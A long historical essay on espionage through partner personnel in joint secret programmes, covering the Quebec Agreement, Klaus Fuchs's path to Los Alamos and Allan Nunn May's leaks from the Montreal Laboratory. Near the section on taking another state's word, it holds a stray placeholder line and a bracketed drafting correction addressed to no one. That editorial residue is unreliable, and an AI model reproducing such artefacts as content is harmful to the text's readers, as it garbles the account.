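# Espionage and leakage through partner personnel in multinational sensitive programmes

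## How do joint programmes share secrets, and how can partner staff leak them?

Governments sometimes run secret programmes together, to design a weapon or enrich uranium, for example, and share the results. They do so because one has the money and factories, another has the scientists, and duplicating the work would waste both. Each government then gives access to people whom another government chose and vetted, and a few of those people have leaked secrets. In 1950 a British court sentenced the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs to 14 years in prison for giving classified information to the Soviet Union, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), a post on the British government's history blog. In the 1970s the metallurgist A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs to Pakistan from a subcontractor of URENCO, the British, Dutch and West German uranium-enrichment consortium. Governments that developed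 advanced AI jointly would face much the same decision about whom to trust.

### The wartime atomic partnership

The fullest record comes from the American, British and Canadian atomic work of the 1940s. Britain was early to take the bomb seriously. In July 1941 a committee of British scientists reported that a uranium bomb was feasible, and the government set up an organisation to pursue it under the cover name Tube Alloys. The American effort, the Manhattan Project, soon outgrew it. By August 1942 the US Army had taken over the project under General Leslie Groves and ran it through an engineering office called the Manhattan District. The two countries had been exchanging information freely, but the army's security rules limited the exchange to little more than gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium, and the use of heavy water in reactors (Fakley, *The British Mission*, 1983).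 The British considered continuing alone but concluded that they would finish too late to affect the war in Europe. They spent about half a million pounds on the work in 1943, when the American estimate for the whole project had already passed a thousand million dollars.

President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill ended the quarrel with the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943. The two governments promised never to use the bomb against each other, and to use it against anyone else only with each other's consent. Under the third clause, neither would "communicate any information about Tube Alloys to third parties except by mutual consent". Under the fourth, the American president would set the terms on which Britain might profit commercially from the work after the war. The fifth set up the Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian,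 to agree the programme of work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes over what the agreement meant.

The same clause set three levels of sharing. Committee members and their immediate technical advisers could exchange everything. Scientists could exchange information fully with those in the other country who worked on the same part of the research. The committee had to approve separate arrangements, case by case, for sharing information on the design and running of the big plants. The agreement has no provision on how either government should check the people it sent.

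Canada had a seat on the committee without being a party to the agreement. Churchill sent the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, a copy of the signed text on the same day. In the accompanying letter, which the Churchill Archives Centre holds, he said that Roosevelt had accepted C. D. Howe as Canada's representative.

The partnership then worked through two groups of people. The first, the British Mission, consisted of scientists whom Britain sent to work in American laboratories. About 35 joined the team at Berkeley, California, and 19 went to Los Alamos, New Mexico, where the Americans designed the bomb. Fakley counts six who became heads of joint groups at Los Alamos. The second group worked at the Montreal Laboratory, which opened at the end of 1942 under Canada's National Research Council to develop reactors. Its core was a team from Cambridge that included several refugees from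 occupied Europe. American officials had been reluctant to have that team in the United States, partly because only one of its six senior scientists was British, and Montreal was a compromise. Members of the Montreal staff later visited the American reactor laboratory in Chicago.

How much the United States needed British and Canadian help to build the atomic bomb is disputed. The question matters because working alone would have been the surest way to avoid leaks through partners. Groves acknowledged a substantial British contribution but held that the United States could have managed without it. The US congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), however, reports that American scientists almost unanimously believed the bomb would have come significantly later without their British and Canadian colleagues.

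### Hosts, partners and clearances

The host state is the country where the sensitive work takes place, or the one that mainly controls it. One partnership can have several hosts, as when the United States hosted Los Alamos and Canada hosted Montreal. A member state is any state that formally takes part, including the host.

Partner personnel are people who work in or for the programme but joined through a state other than the host. They may be seconded scientists, liaison officials or employees of a contractor. Britain, for example, sent Otto Frisch to Los Alamos, where he led the group that first demonstrated the critical mass of uranium-235, the amount that sustains a chain reaction. An insider is anyone who misuses authorised access, whatever their nationality. David Greenglass, an American army sergeant who worked as a machinist at Los Alamos and gave sketches of the bomb to a Soviet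 courier, was an insider but not one of the partner personnel.

Vetting means the checks that a state makes before it lets a person see secrets, and a clearance is the permission that may follow. The decision to grant one depends on how the state expects the person to behave and how much it needs their work, so an official can read a bad report and still grant the clearance. In June 1943 an army investigator concluded that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, "may still be connected with the Communist Party". General Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project, read the file, visited the laboratory and in July ordered the clearance anyway because he thought Oppenheimer essential to the project, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history. A state can also withdraw a clearance from someone who is not accused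 of disloyalty. The British government did this to Dr Davison, a scientist in its atomic programme, after a Cabinet discussion, Time magazine reported. He had relatives in Russia, and the government feared that the Soviets could blackmail him by threatening them.

Compartmentalisation divides secret work so that each person sees only what the job requires. Groves called it "the very heart of security". The Manhattan District split up the blueprints of its production plants so that no single reader could grasp the whole, and forbade manufacturers to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place. In June 1943 Groves and the heads of the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories agreed in detail what information the two sites could exchange, and named the people who could share it. Los Alamos could discuss the most sensitive matters with Chicago only by sending Oppenheimer or a designated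 group leader there.

Many of the scientists hated compartmentalisation. Leo Szilard, one of the project's physicists, told Congress after the war that the United States could have had uranium-235 for bombs eighteen months sooner if the relevant facts had not been kept in separate compartments. That was one man's estimate, and Groves believed that the rule had made people work faster by keeping them to their own tasks. The British complained that the Americans used compartmentalisation as an excuse to withhold information from them.

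Compartmentalisation did reduce the number of people who could do great harm. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy puts the wartime workforce of the three countries at around 200,000, of whom only a few hundred could have given the Soviet Union sweeping information of vital importance. But compartments protect least against the experts a host most wants from a partner. A theoretical physicist who must connect the results of several groups needs access to information from each of them.

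### Taking another state's word

British security officials vetted the British scientists bound for Los Alamos. The British Supply Mission in North America assured Groves that British security had cleared every member of the British Mission before departure, and the Manhattan District admitted them without receiving or asking for the evidence behind those decisions. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, Britain had vouched for Fuchs and two other scientists in writing, and the Americans did not inquire further "because the United Kingdom is a sovereign nation".

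An FBI_PLACEHOLDER

[Correction: the unfinished line just above, "An" plus a placeholder marker, is a drafting slip of mine and should be deleted. The section continues here.]

According to the FBI file on Fuchs, the Manhattan District never asked the bureau to investigate him or anyone else in the British Mission. This practice continued after the war. In February 1950, the month of Fuchs's arrest, the US Atomic Energy Commission, the project's civilian successor, stated that it still accepted British and Canadian clearances, "just as they accept ours". A month later the FBI suggested that the foreign security service should at least provide a written report on each person, and that the person should fill in a questionnaire for the bureau to see.

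Both American accounts need some caution. The FBI had reason to show that the failure was elsewhere, and Hansard (1951) records that the British prime minister told the Commons in June 1951 that he did not necessarily accept everything in the congressional document. But the commission's own answer supports both accounts on this point.

Accepting a partner's word made sense because a state usually knows its own citizens better than a foreign investigator could, and a host that insists on checking everyone must expect the same treatment for its own staff. The arrangement fails when the vouching state knows little about the person. Fuchs had grown up in Germany, an enemy country where Britain could make no inquiries, but the assurance for him looked like any other, so the Americans could not tell how thorough the check had been.

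The Americans could question British Mission staff when they chose to. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in the Mission, had refused to take British or American nationality. According to the Nuclear Secrecy blog, Groves overlooked this at the request of the Mission's head, James Chadwick, but only after personally interviewing Rotblat.

### Four routes out

An outside power may recruit a partner's employee. Soviet officers at the embassy in Ottawa sought out Allan Nunn May, a British physicist at the Montreal Laboratory, already knowing that he was a Communist and an atomic scientist. Fuchs, by contrast, approached the Soviets himself. In either case, the partner state that sent the employee is a victim along with the host.

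A seconded expert may also take knowledge home to their own government, without any disloyalty to it, and the host cannot take back what the expert remembers. Fakley, a British defence official, writes that Britain benefited considerably from the wartime work and went on to build its own bomb while American law barred cooperation on weapon design. Whether this counts as a leak depends on what the host had agreed to. A memorandum in the US State Department records quotes a 1944 understanding between Roosevelt and Churchill that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat, so Britain had grounds to think the knowledge was partly its own.

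Contractors' employees can also leak secrets by copying material. The Manhattan District dealt with thousands of contracting firms. Its inspectors monitored how the firms stored documents, and when a contract ended, officials made sure that the firm returned or protected its classified papers. That final check would not reveal that an employee had copied a drawing, because the original would still be in place.

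Finally, a member state may itself divert what it received, by giving it to a third country or using it for a purpose the others never approved. The third and fourth clauses of the Quebec Agreement address this danger, but the agreement provides for no inspections or penalties. Better vetting would not prevent such diversion, because the official who hands over the papers is obeying orders.

Remote hacking differs from all of these because a hacker breaks into a computer from outside, whereas partner personnel have authorised access and a member state already holds the material. Stronger network defences therefore do little to stop leaks by partner personnel or member states. The two can overlap, as when an employee gives a hacker a password, but the leak still begins with a cleared person. The atomic spies did not need to break in, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that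 checks on people matter more than barriers and document controls.

### States, people or checks

Adding a member state to a programme usually gives more people access, makes the host rely on another vetting service whose work it cannot see, and makes the new member's government a possible source of diversion. These changes can also happen separately. A host could admit a fourth state and keep the number of cleared people fixed, or keep its old partners and double the staff.

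The danger of leaks may depend on the number of states in a programme, the number of people with access, or the quality of the checks. If it depends on the number of states, small partnerships should be safer than large ones, but the states can be hard to count. Two governments signed the Quebec Agreement and three sat on its committee, while the Montreal Laboratory drew scientists from France, Austria, Czechoslovakia and Italy, none of which was a member. If the danger depends on access, a host should worry about how many people can see the central secrets, regardless of who sent them. If it depends on the checks, one careless partner could do more damage than several careful ones. The cases of Fuchs, Nunn May, the British diplomat Donald Maclean and Khan can be used to test these explanations.

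## How did Klaus Fuchs get from British vetting to Los Alamos?

Klaus Fuchs grew up in Germany, the son of a Lutheran pastor who later became a Quaker. As a student he moved from the Social Democrats to the Communist Party, and after Hitler took power in 1933 he escaped through France to Britain. He did physics research at Bristol and then Edinburgh. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, he later confessed that he had mixed mainly with Marxists during his six pre-war years in England.

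Britain interned Fuchs after war broke out, first on the Isle of Man and then in Canada. It did so because he was a German citizen, according to *Klaus Fuchs*, a short history on MI5's website, so neither his internment nor his release established anything about his politics. By 1941 he was back in Edinburgh, and a physicist in Birmingham wanted him for secret work.

### Why MI5's doubts failed in 1941

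The physicist was Rudolf Peierls, also a refugee from Germany, who had become a British citizen in 1940 and was working on the theory of the uranium bomb. The government knew by 1941 that Gestapo reports had named Fuchs as a Communist, but it could not check them during the war with Germany. An accusation by the Nazi secret police against an anti-Nazi refugee was also easy to discount.

Kassimeris and Price (2023), in *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’*, a study that draws on MI5's files, write that Fuchs received his clearance despite MI5's concerns and that Peierls vouched for him. They explain that such concerns carried little weight because winning the war came first, and that a significant number of scientists with communist beliefs got clearances the government would have refused them in peacetime.

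Fuchs may have started work before he was cleared, which may have weakened the objection further, since a refusal would have meant removing a man who was already doing the work. Peierls recalled that when he asked for clearance, officials first instructed him to tell Fuchs "as little as possible", and that in due course Fuchs got full clearance and started work in May 1941. Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, a post on a history blog that is critical of Peierls, disputes that sequence. It cites a letter in which Peierls admitted that he had to wait for the clearance, and says that the process dragged on for several months. Some MI5 staff later expressed horror at how carelessly the ministries had proceeded.

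Fuchs said in his confession that he accepted the job without knowing what it was, and decided to inform the Soviet Union once he learned its purpose. That purpose could not be hidden for long from a theorist doing the calculations. Late in 1941 he offered information to Jürgen Kuczynski, an exiled German Communist, which led to a contact in the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence agency. He was spying within months of joining the project, and British security did not find out for another eight years.

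### The assurance to Groves

*What's the Context?* notes that Britain also made Fuchs a citizen. Naturalisation added nothing to what MI5 knew about his years in Germany. When the government picked its team for the United States in 1943, he had done two years of secret work with no known breach of security. But since 1942 he had been meeting Ursula Beurton, a GRU agent code-named SONYA, in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to give her secret documents.

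A foreign background did not make Fuchs stand out either. *Los Alamos and the British Mission* (Piccolo, 2023) names seven members of the mission who had come to Britain as refugees, among them Peierls, Otto Frisch, Joseph Rotblat and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. If the Americans had refused every refugee, they would have lost some of the people they most wanted.

The British assurance to Groves covered the whole Mission. It was accurate, since Britain had cleared Fuchs, but it did not set out the evidence for and against him, including the Gestapo reports and MI5's concerns. On the day the news of his arrest broke in February 1950, Groves said that the British government had vouched for Fuchs's "responsibility, discretion, and loyalty", as it had for all the others.

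The claim that Groves knew about the Communist allegation against Fuchs and accepted the risk anyway is speculation unless a document shows that somebody told him about the Gestapo reports. He had accepted a similar risk with Oppenheimer, but only after reading an adverse file. In Fuchs's case, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy heard Groves in closed session in 1950 and still reported that the Manhattan District had taken the British assurances on trust.

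### A posting the British tried to prevent

Fuchs began work in New York in December 1943, in a small British team that helped the Americans with gaseous diffusion. The method pumps uranium as a gas through porous barriers that the lighter isotope crosses slightly faster. He was one of three Britons with access to all phases of the diffusion research at Columbia University. He could do serious damage there, but he did not yet know how the Americans meant to build the bomb.

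Chadwick, the Mission's head, wanted to send Fuchs back to England. In July 1944 he described the plan to Peierls, who had already moved to Los Alamos (Chadwick, 1944, *Letter From Chadwick to Peierls, about Klaus Fuchs*). Frank Kearton, an engineer in the New York team, believed Britain could not continue any work on diffusion plants without Fuchs. Fuchs agreed, and told Chadwick that he could make a special contribution in England, but at Los Alamos he would be one of many and make no significant difference.

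Chadwick could not openly refuse if Groves approved a request for Fuchs, because he could hardly hold a man back for English work that had no bearing on the war. He therefore asked Peierls to make sure that the request never came. Peierls was to arrange for Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, to tell Groves, if asked, that Fuchs would not be especially useful there. He was to do this "by suggestion rather than direct action".

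The plan failed, and Fuchs went to Los Alamos in August. In a commentary published with Chadwick's letter, the writer Brian Cathcart says he does not know why. Peierls told London only that the decision had been "difficult". Cathcart also considers why a spy would have wanted to avoid the country's most secret laboratory. Fuchs may have been absorbed in his diffusion work, or feared he could not get information out of New Mexico, or perhaps had had enough of spying. He did not yet know about the implosion design, the use of plutonium in weapons, or the Hanford reactors that produced it, so he may honestly have thought the interesting problems were elsewhere.

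Soviet intelligence had also expected Fuchs to return to Britain. *A review of Atomic* (Dombey, 2010) quotes a cable that Moscow sent to its New York station on 16 November 1944, which reported that CHARLES, the codename for Fuchs, had not left for "the ISLAND" (Britain) but was at "Camp 2" (Los Alamos).

Fuchs reached Los Alamos, the centre of the programme, because American physicists needed theorists and the British depended too much on American goodwill to refuse. These documents rule out the possibility that he worked his way there as a Soviet agent. During his eight months in New York, compartmentalisation had kept knowledge of the plutonium bomb from him, but the transfer removed that barrier. Groves's 1950 statement cites no new check before the move, only the British government's assurance.

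### What he passed, and to whom

| When | Where he worked | Who received it | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1941 to 1943 | Birmingham | A GRU contact, then Ursula Beurton | British research for Tube Alloys |
| 1944 | New York | Harry Gold | Gaseous diffusion |
| From February 1945 | Los Alamos | Harry Gold | Bomb design, including implosion |
| Late 1940s, until 1949 | Harwell | Soviet contacts in Britain | Post-war British atomic research |

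According to Cathcart, Fuchs at first meant only to alert the Soviet Union that a bomb was possible. His contacts persuaded him to give more. For a time he insisted on passing only his own work, but he later dropped that limit.

Fuchs's courier in New York was Harry Gold, an American he knew as "Raymond". According to Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*, which cites the historian Allen Weinstein, Soviet intelligence used Gold because it thought an experienced American was safer than a Russian officer. For the first meeting, Fuchs was to stand at the door of a settlement house on Henry Street on the first or third Saturday of the month, holding a green book and a tennis ball. Gold would wear gloves and carry a third glove. They met several times in the first half of 1944.

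The move to Los Alamos interrupted Fuchs's contact with Gold. Fuchs had told Gold that he might go to New Mexico, which Gold heard as Mexico, and then left without confirming it. On the way he telephoned his sister in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Soviet intelligence learned of the move through her in November. He did not meet Gold again until he visited her the following February, so the most damaging part of his espionage began about six months after he arrived at the laboratory.

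He then handed over information including the design of the implosion bomb, in which shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. On 10 April 1945 Moscow cabled New York that CHARLES's information was "of great value". It covered the explosive method of setting off the bomb and, for the first time from that station, the electromagnetic method of separating uranium. Fuchs had come to the United States to work on diffusion, so by then he was reporting well beyond his speciality. He also passed on early American thinking about the hydrogen bomb.

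Most of this list depends on Fuchs's own statements and on intercepted cables, and he could have told his questioners too much or too little. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy mentioned the remote possibility that he had "overconfessed", claiming to have betrayed secrets he had not, in the hope that the authorities would publish them and the Soviets would read them. MI5 calls the confession "somewhat partial" and says that he consistently refused to discuss some aspects of his spying. The cables are firmer evidence for 1944 and 1945 because his handlers wrote them at the time and did not expect a British court to consider them.

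### VENONA and the confession

VENONA was the code name for the British and American effort to read Soviet secret messages. Poor Soviet security practices allowed American codebreakers to decipher many of them after the war. Some described an agent identified only by the code name REST, which Moscow changed to CHARLES in October 1944. By 1949 investigators had narrowed the suspects to Fuchs and Peierls, both German-born theorists from the British Mission.

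Peierls looked like a strong candidate. He knew more about the bomb than almost anyone else in the mission, his wife was Russian, and he had visited the Soviet Union in 1937. But a cable of 15 June 1944 mentioned a report from REST numbered MSN-12. The British scientists in New York wrote the MSN reports, and Fuchs wrote number 12. The November cable added that CHARLES had flown to Chicago and telephoned his sister. Fuchs had visited the Chicago laboratory on official business in late 1944, while Peierls stayed at Los Alamos. Dombey, a friend of Peierls who had publicly defended him against the charge of spying, thinks the Chicago trip settles the matter. His friendship gives him a reason to think so, but British security reached the same conclusion and closed its file on Peierls in 1953.

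Neither government could use the cables in court because they were secret, and Dombey adds that English and American courts would not have admitted them as evidence. MI5 intercepted Fuchs's post and telephone calls from July 1949 but found nothing incriminating, so prosecuting him required a confession.

Fuchs now headed the theoretical physics division at Harwell, Britain's atomic research laboratory. He told the authorities there that his father had accepted a university post in communist East Germany. William Skardon, a former police officer who worked for MI5, used this as a reason to talk to him over several months. In December 1949 Skardon told Fuchs that MI5 knew he was a spy. Fuchs denied it, but confessed about a month later. A review of Robert Williams's biography in The New York Review of Books gives a larger role to Henry Arnold, the Harwell security officer, and describes him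 as a "guardedly suspicious friend" to whom Fuchs first began to open up.

By then Fuchs had stopped spying. He said he had come to disapprove of many Soviet actions, and that after missing one meeting through illness he decided not to attend the next. He described his earlier state of mind as a "controlled schizophrenia" that let him be happy among friends while he deceived them. His colleagues had noticed nothing. Bethe said after the arrest that if Fuchs was a spy, he had "played his role absolutely perfectly".

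The trial on 1 March 1950 lasted an hour and a half. Fuchs pleaded guilty to four charges under the Official Secrets Act, and the Lord Chief Justice sentenced him to 14 years, the maximum. His arrest had already halted atomic talks between Britain, the United States and Canada. Hansard (1950) records that one member of the Commons asked in what circumstances "a member of the Communist Party and a former alien" had been screened. Another asked why the American secret service, and not the British, had found the leak. The prime minister, Clement Attlee, refused to discuss sources of intelligence.

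### Would American vetting have stopped him?

The Manhattan District gave the FBI Fuchs's name in March 1944, after the bureau asked who was in the British Mission, and reported his transfer to Los Alamos that August. Neither message led to an investigation, because the army handled the project's security through its own officials and the FBI had agreed in 1943 to stay out unless military intelligence asked for help. A February 1950 press report, Papers Past's *Charge Against Klaus Fuchs*, describes testimony by J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, that the atomic project had not notified the bureau about Fuchs at the time. That may be true of the day Fuchs arrived, but it does not fit the 1944 messages.

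The army would therefore have carried out any American check, and like MI5, it could not make inquiries in Germany. But Fuchs's sister lived in Massachusetts, and American investigators later recorded that her husband had belonged to the Communist Party. A diligent officer might have found this and asked more questions, but he would still have had no evidence of espionage. The army also did not turn away everyone with communist connections. It assigned David Greenglass, a former member of the Young Communist League, to Los Alamos.

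Surveillance would not necessarily have exposed him either. In late 1946 Arnold passed his concerns about Fuchs to MI5, which watched him for several months from January 1947 and reviewed the old allegations of communist activity. Kassimeris and Price recount that Fuchs had by chance broken off contact with his handlers, and the watchers found nothing. Fuchs stayed at Harwell even though the political climate had changed. In November 1946 Michael Serpell, an MI5 officer, had written that a refugee scientist's "possible danger to security" would now be a prime issue whatever the value of his work.

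When Fuchs returned to the United States after the war, the Americans still took Britain's word for him, though they no longer had the excuse of wartime haste. In October 1947, a British office in Washington asked the Atomic Energy Commission to clear him for a conference on which wartime atomic information the three countries could release. The commission agreed in just over two weeks and did not ask the FBI to check him, although a new law had made the bureau responsible for investigating the project's staff.

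A request to see the British evidence would have had a better chance of stopping Fuchs than a separate American investigation. Groves would have learned of the Gestapo reports and MI5's concerns, and he would have had to decide whether Fuchs was worth the risk. In 1943 he might well have said yes. Saying no would have been easier in the summer of 1944, because Chadwick wanted Fuchs back in England and was already looking for a tactful way to get him there. Los Alamos would have lost a man Bethe considered one of the most valuable in his division. But sending Fuchs home would have kept him away from the implosion work, though he could still have spied in Britain.

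Historians' accounts of how Fuchs reached Los Alamos depend partly on what they think went wrong in 1941. In Kassimeris and Price's account, the British put the war first and accepted people they would otherwise have refused, so a fuller file might not have changed the decision. Coldspur stresses careless ministries, which implies that an orderly procedure could have kept Fuchs out. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy gave most weight to the strains of war in a three-nation partnership. The evidence for 1941 fits Kassimeris and Price best, since MI5 raised its concerns and Fuchs was cleared anyway. Their account does not excuse what happened in 1943, when the Americans accepted him without learning that there had been any concerns.

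## What leaked from the Montreal Laboratory, and to whom?

The United States had little say over who worked at the Montreal Laboratory, so it tried to control what information the laboratory received. Only two of the first eight staff there were British. Two were French, two Austrian, one Czechoslovak and one Swiss. One of the Austrians, Hans von Halban, had come from a Paris research group and directed the work. The staff later grew to more than 300, about half of them Canadians the physicist George Laurence had recruited.

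### What the Americans told Montreal

The laboratory's reactors were to produce plutonium and use heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily.

The Americans imposed restrictions almost as soon as the laboratory opened. According to Theatrum Belli's *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys*, which summarises a French thesis, the Americans cut the French scientists off from the results at Chicago, where Enrico Fermi's team had achieved the first chain reaction in December 1942. Halban had toured the American laboratories without grasping how large the effort was. He lost his last chance to build the first heavy-water reactor when Fermi decided to build one himself. The Americans also controlled the heavy water that Montreal needed. By June 1943 work had stopped, and the Canadian government proposed closing the laboratory.

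The Quebec Agreement revived the Montreal project, but the partners did not settle the rules until May 1944. The Americans agreed to help Canada build a heavy-water reactor and to share what they knew about corrosion and radiation damage. They would not explain the chemistry of plutonium, but they would supply irradiated uranium so that Montreal's chemists could work out how to extract plutonium themselves. An American liaison office opened in Montreal, and John Cockcroft of Cambridge replaced Halban as director. The partners also agreed that scientists who were not British subjects would leave.

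Both restrictions had gaps. Cockcroft kept the French chemists Bertrand Goldschmidt and Jules Guéron until the end of 1945, and Lew Kowarski, a member of the old Paris group, joined the laboratory after the rule was agreed. Goldschmidt had also worked on plutonium chemistry in Chicago in 1942, before the Americans put the subject off limits.

### How Soviet intelligence recruited Nunn May

Allan Nunn May was English, so the nationality rule did not apply to him. Born in Birmingham in 1911, he studied physics at Cambridge and became a lecturer at King's College London. He joined the Communist Party in the 1930s and had let his membership lapse by 1940. British security cleared him even though his party membership, unlike Fuchs's early political activity, had been in Britain. He joined the Cambridge reactor team and moved with it to Montreal in January 1943.

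He was already a Soviet source by then. At Cambridge he had seen an American report that Germany might be able to build a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and had passed it to a Soviet contact. He left this out of his 1946 confession, which starts with his time in Canada.

Most of the evidence about his time in Canada comes from Soviet embassy papers that a Canadian royal commission published in June 1946. The commission heard 116 witnesses and studied about 1,000 exhibits, according to *The Report of the Royal Commission* (Taschereau and Kellock, 1946). Robert Taschereau and R. L. Kellock were both judges of the Supreme Court of Canada.

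Moscow had Nunn May on file as a secret party member, according to Time's *Alek Goes Free*. The head of Soviet military intelligence told Colonel Nikolai Zabotin, the military attaché in Ottawa, to contact Nunn May through Sam Carr, an organiser of the Canadian Communist Party. Instead, one of Zabotin's officers, Lieutenant Pavel Angelov, went directly to Nunn May's flat in Montreal.

The commission wrote that the first visit came soon after Nunn May arrived in Canada, but its own evidence fits a later date. In February 1946 Nunn May said it had taken place about a year earlier, and in the spring of 1945 Zabotin's staff were still instructing Angelov to make the approach. Moscow seems to have left a willing source in Montreal unused for about two years.

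By then Nunn May knew more than the Montreal rules allowed for, because he had visited the Chicago laboratory several times and done experiments there with American physicists. In a letter that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy later published, Groves wrote that he had refused Nunn May a further visit in the spring of 1945. Groves thought he was learning too much about recent American work for any one visitor, though he did not suspect him of anything.

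### What he handed over, and why

On 9 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Hiroshima, Zabotin telegraphed Moscow with facts from "Alek", his cover name for Nunn May. The Americans had tested a bomb in New Mexico. The bomb they dropped on Japan used uranium-235, and a plant at Clinton, Tennessee, was producing 400 grams of it a day. Plutonium output was probably twice as large. Anyone who knew roughly how much material a bomb needed could use such figures to estimate how fast the Americans could make more. (The printed telegram bears the date 9 July, which must be a slip, since it mentions the bomb dropped on Japan.)

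Nunn May also gave Angelov samples of uranium-235 and uranium-233, an isotope that reactors can make from thorium. His confession and Zabotin's telegrams agree on much of this, but he played down his own part.

| | Zabotin's telegrams | Nunn May's confession |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-233 | 162 micrograms, as oxide on platinum | About a tenth of a milligram, on platinum foil |
| Uranium-235 | No sample in the telegram of 9 August | About a milligram of oxide, slightly enriched |
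| Information | Output figures, the New Mexico test, a radio-controlled anti-aircraft shell | A written report, mostly on matters published since or soon to appear; very little on the shell |
| Payment | 500 dollars | "Some dollars" in a bottle of whisky, which he took unwillingly |

The samples were far too small to use in a weapon, but Moscow wanted them enough that Zabotin's deputy, Lieutenant Colonel Motinov, flew there with them. According to a later story, the uranium injured him so badly that he needed blood transfusions for the rest of his life. That is hard to believe, because there was only a milligram or so of it and its radiation hardly penetrates skin.

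The value of the written report is harder to judge. Three days after Zabotin's telegram, the US government released the Smyth Report, its account of the project, which made some of the information public. The commission insisted that the information had not been published when Nunn May handed it over. It also concluded, based on Cockcroft's evidence, that the material would have helped Soviet research considerably. But it was just as firm that nobody in Canada knew how to make an atomic bomb.

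The commission put Nunn May's total payment at no less than 700 dollars and two bottles of whisky. The money was about two and a half months' pay for an embassy cipher clerk, and he later said he had burned it. Greed explains little of what he did. He told the police that he wanted to make sure the United States was not the only country to develop atomic energy, and that the affair had been "extremely painful".

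After his release from prison in 1952, Nunn May gave a further reason, that he had wanted to help defeat Germany and Japan. The dates count against this, because Germany had already surrendered when Angelov was collecting samples and figures from him, and Nunn May was arranging to continue the contact in London. His worry about an American monopoly fits the dates better. The judge who sentenced him spoke of the "crass conceit" of a man who decided such a question alone, after signing an undertaking to keep the secret.

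### Gouzenko and the six-month wait

Nunn May last visited the reactor site at Chalk River, Ontario, on 3 September 1945 and then left for England. On the night of 5 September, Igor Gouzenko, Zabotin's cipher clerk, walked out of the embassy with papers, 109 by the usual count, including telegrams he had enciphered or deciphered himself. Embassy staff led by Vitali Pavlov, the head of the Soviet secret police in Canada, came to his flat at night to get the papers back. Gouzenko told his story to the Canadian police.

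Gouzenko had never knowingly met any of the agents and knew several of them only by cover names. Nunn May, whose cover name was Alek, was one of the easier ones to trace because Zabotin had told Moscow that he would be working at King's College in London. An MI5 file in the National Archives lists a telegram of 18 September about the questioning of Gouzenko, code-named CORBY. British intelligence therefore knew of the defection nearly six months before the police arrested Nunn May.

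They waited partly because they hoped to catch him in the act. According to the telegrams, he was to meet his next contact on Great Russell Street, opposite the British Museum, on 7, 17 or 27 October. Nunn May was to carry *The Times* under his left arm, and the other man would hold *Picture Post* and ask him the shortest way to the Strand. Nunn May stayed away, and later explained that secret dealings no longer seemed right to him once governments were publishing information and discussing international control. Moscow also had reason to call off the meeting. A Soviet cable of September 1945, which VENONA codebreakers later read, confirmed a report about the events in Canada from STANLEY, the code name of the British intelligence officer and Soviet agent Kim Philby.

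Without the meeting, the British had telegrams about a man called Alek but little evidence they could use in court, so they needed a confession, as they later would with Fuchs. An early arrest would also have warned the suspects in Canada, and the three governments had not agreed on when to confront the Soviet Union in public. Mackenzie King's government had prepared a secret order on 6 October 1945 that let ministers detain suspects for questioning, but did not use it for four months.

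The American columnist Drew Pearson broke the deadlock by broadcasting the story in early February 1946. King appointed the commission on 5 February, and the police detained the first suspects ten days later. Nunn May signed his confession that month. The police arrested him on 4 March, although the commission's report dates the arrest to February. He pleaded guilty, and on 1 May the court sentenced him to ten years.

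### Study groups as a recruiting ground

The commission found that Zabotin had hardly needed to look for recruits. Communists in Ottawa, Montreal and Toronto already met in small groups to read Marx and Lenin, often disguising the meetings as social or musical evenings. Carr or Fred Rose, a communist member of the Canadian parliament, suggested people from these groups who had useful access. Zabotin sent their details to Moscow, which made its own checks before giving or refusing permission. The cipher clerk Emma Woikin was the only Canadian agent named by the commission who was neither a party member nor a sympathiser, but she admired the Soviet system.

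Recruitment could happen quickly. The commission found no sign that the Canadian scientists Durnford Smith, Edward Mazerall or Israel Halperin had thought of spying before the end of March 1945. Zabotin's staff then told Gordon Lunan, an army captain whom Rose had brought in, to enlist them. By the commission's account, all three were spying within a few weeks. A security check on any of them that February would have found private political views but no record of betrayal.

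The commission probably overstated its case against Halperin. Lunan complained to his Soviet handler that Halperin refused to put anything in writing, said that uranium-235 was impossible to get, and seemed to dislike the requests more as he came to understand them. The commission still listed him among the 14 people it said had passed secrets. It accepted hearsay and sometimes refused witnesses a lawyer when they first asked for one. The affair led to 21 arrests but only 11 convictions. The commission's account of how recruitment worked is stronger than some of its verdicts on individuals, because it rests on Soviet papers that several witnesses confirmed.

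Nunn May was the only person whom the commission found to have disclosed atomic secrets. The Canadians had given away information on radar, submarine detection and explosives, some of it from Britain or the United States. The commission thought that even trivial items could have been valuable to Moscow, which had agents in all three countries and could put the pieces together. This is a weakness of dividing secrets among partners, since an outside power with a source in each can collect all the parts.

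### The French scientists' other loyalty

Information also went from Montreal to France, and the men who passed it on did not think they were betraying anyone. Their claim went back to 1939, when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's Paris group patented methods of releasing and controlling uranium's energy. In an interview with the Nuclear Museum, Halban's son names the four inventors as Joliot-Curie, Kowarski, Francis Perrin and Halban. They assigned their rights to the Centre National de la Recherche Scientifique, the French state's research agency.

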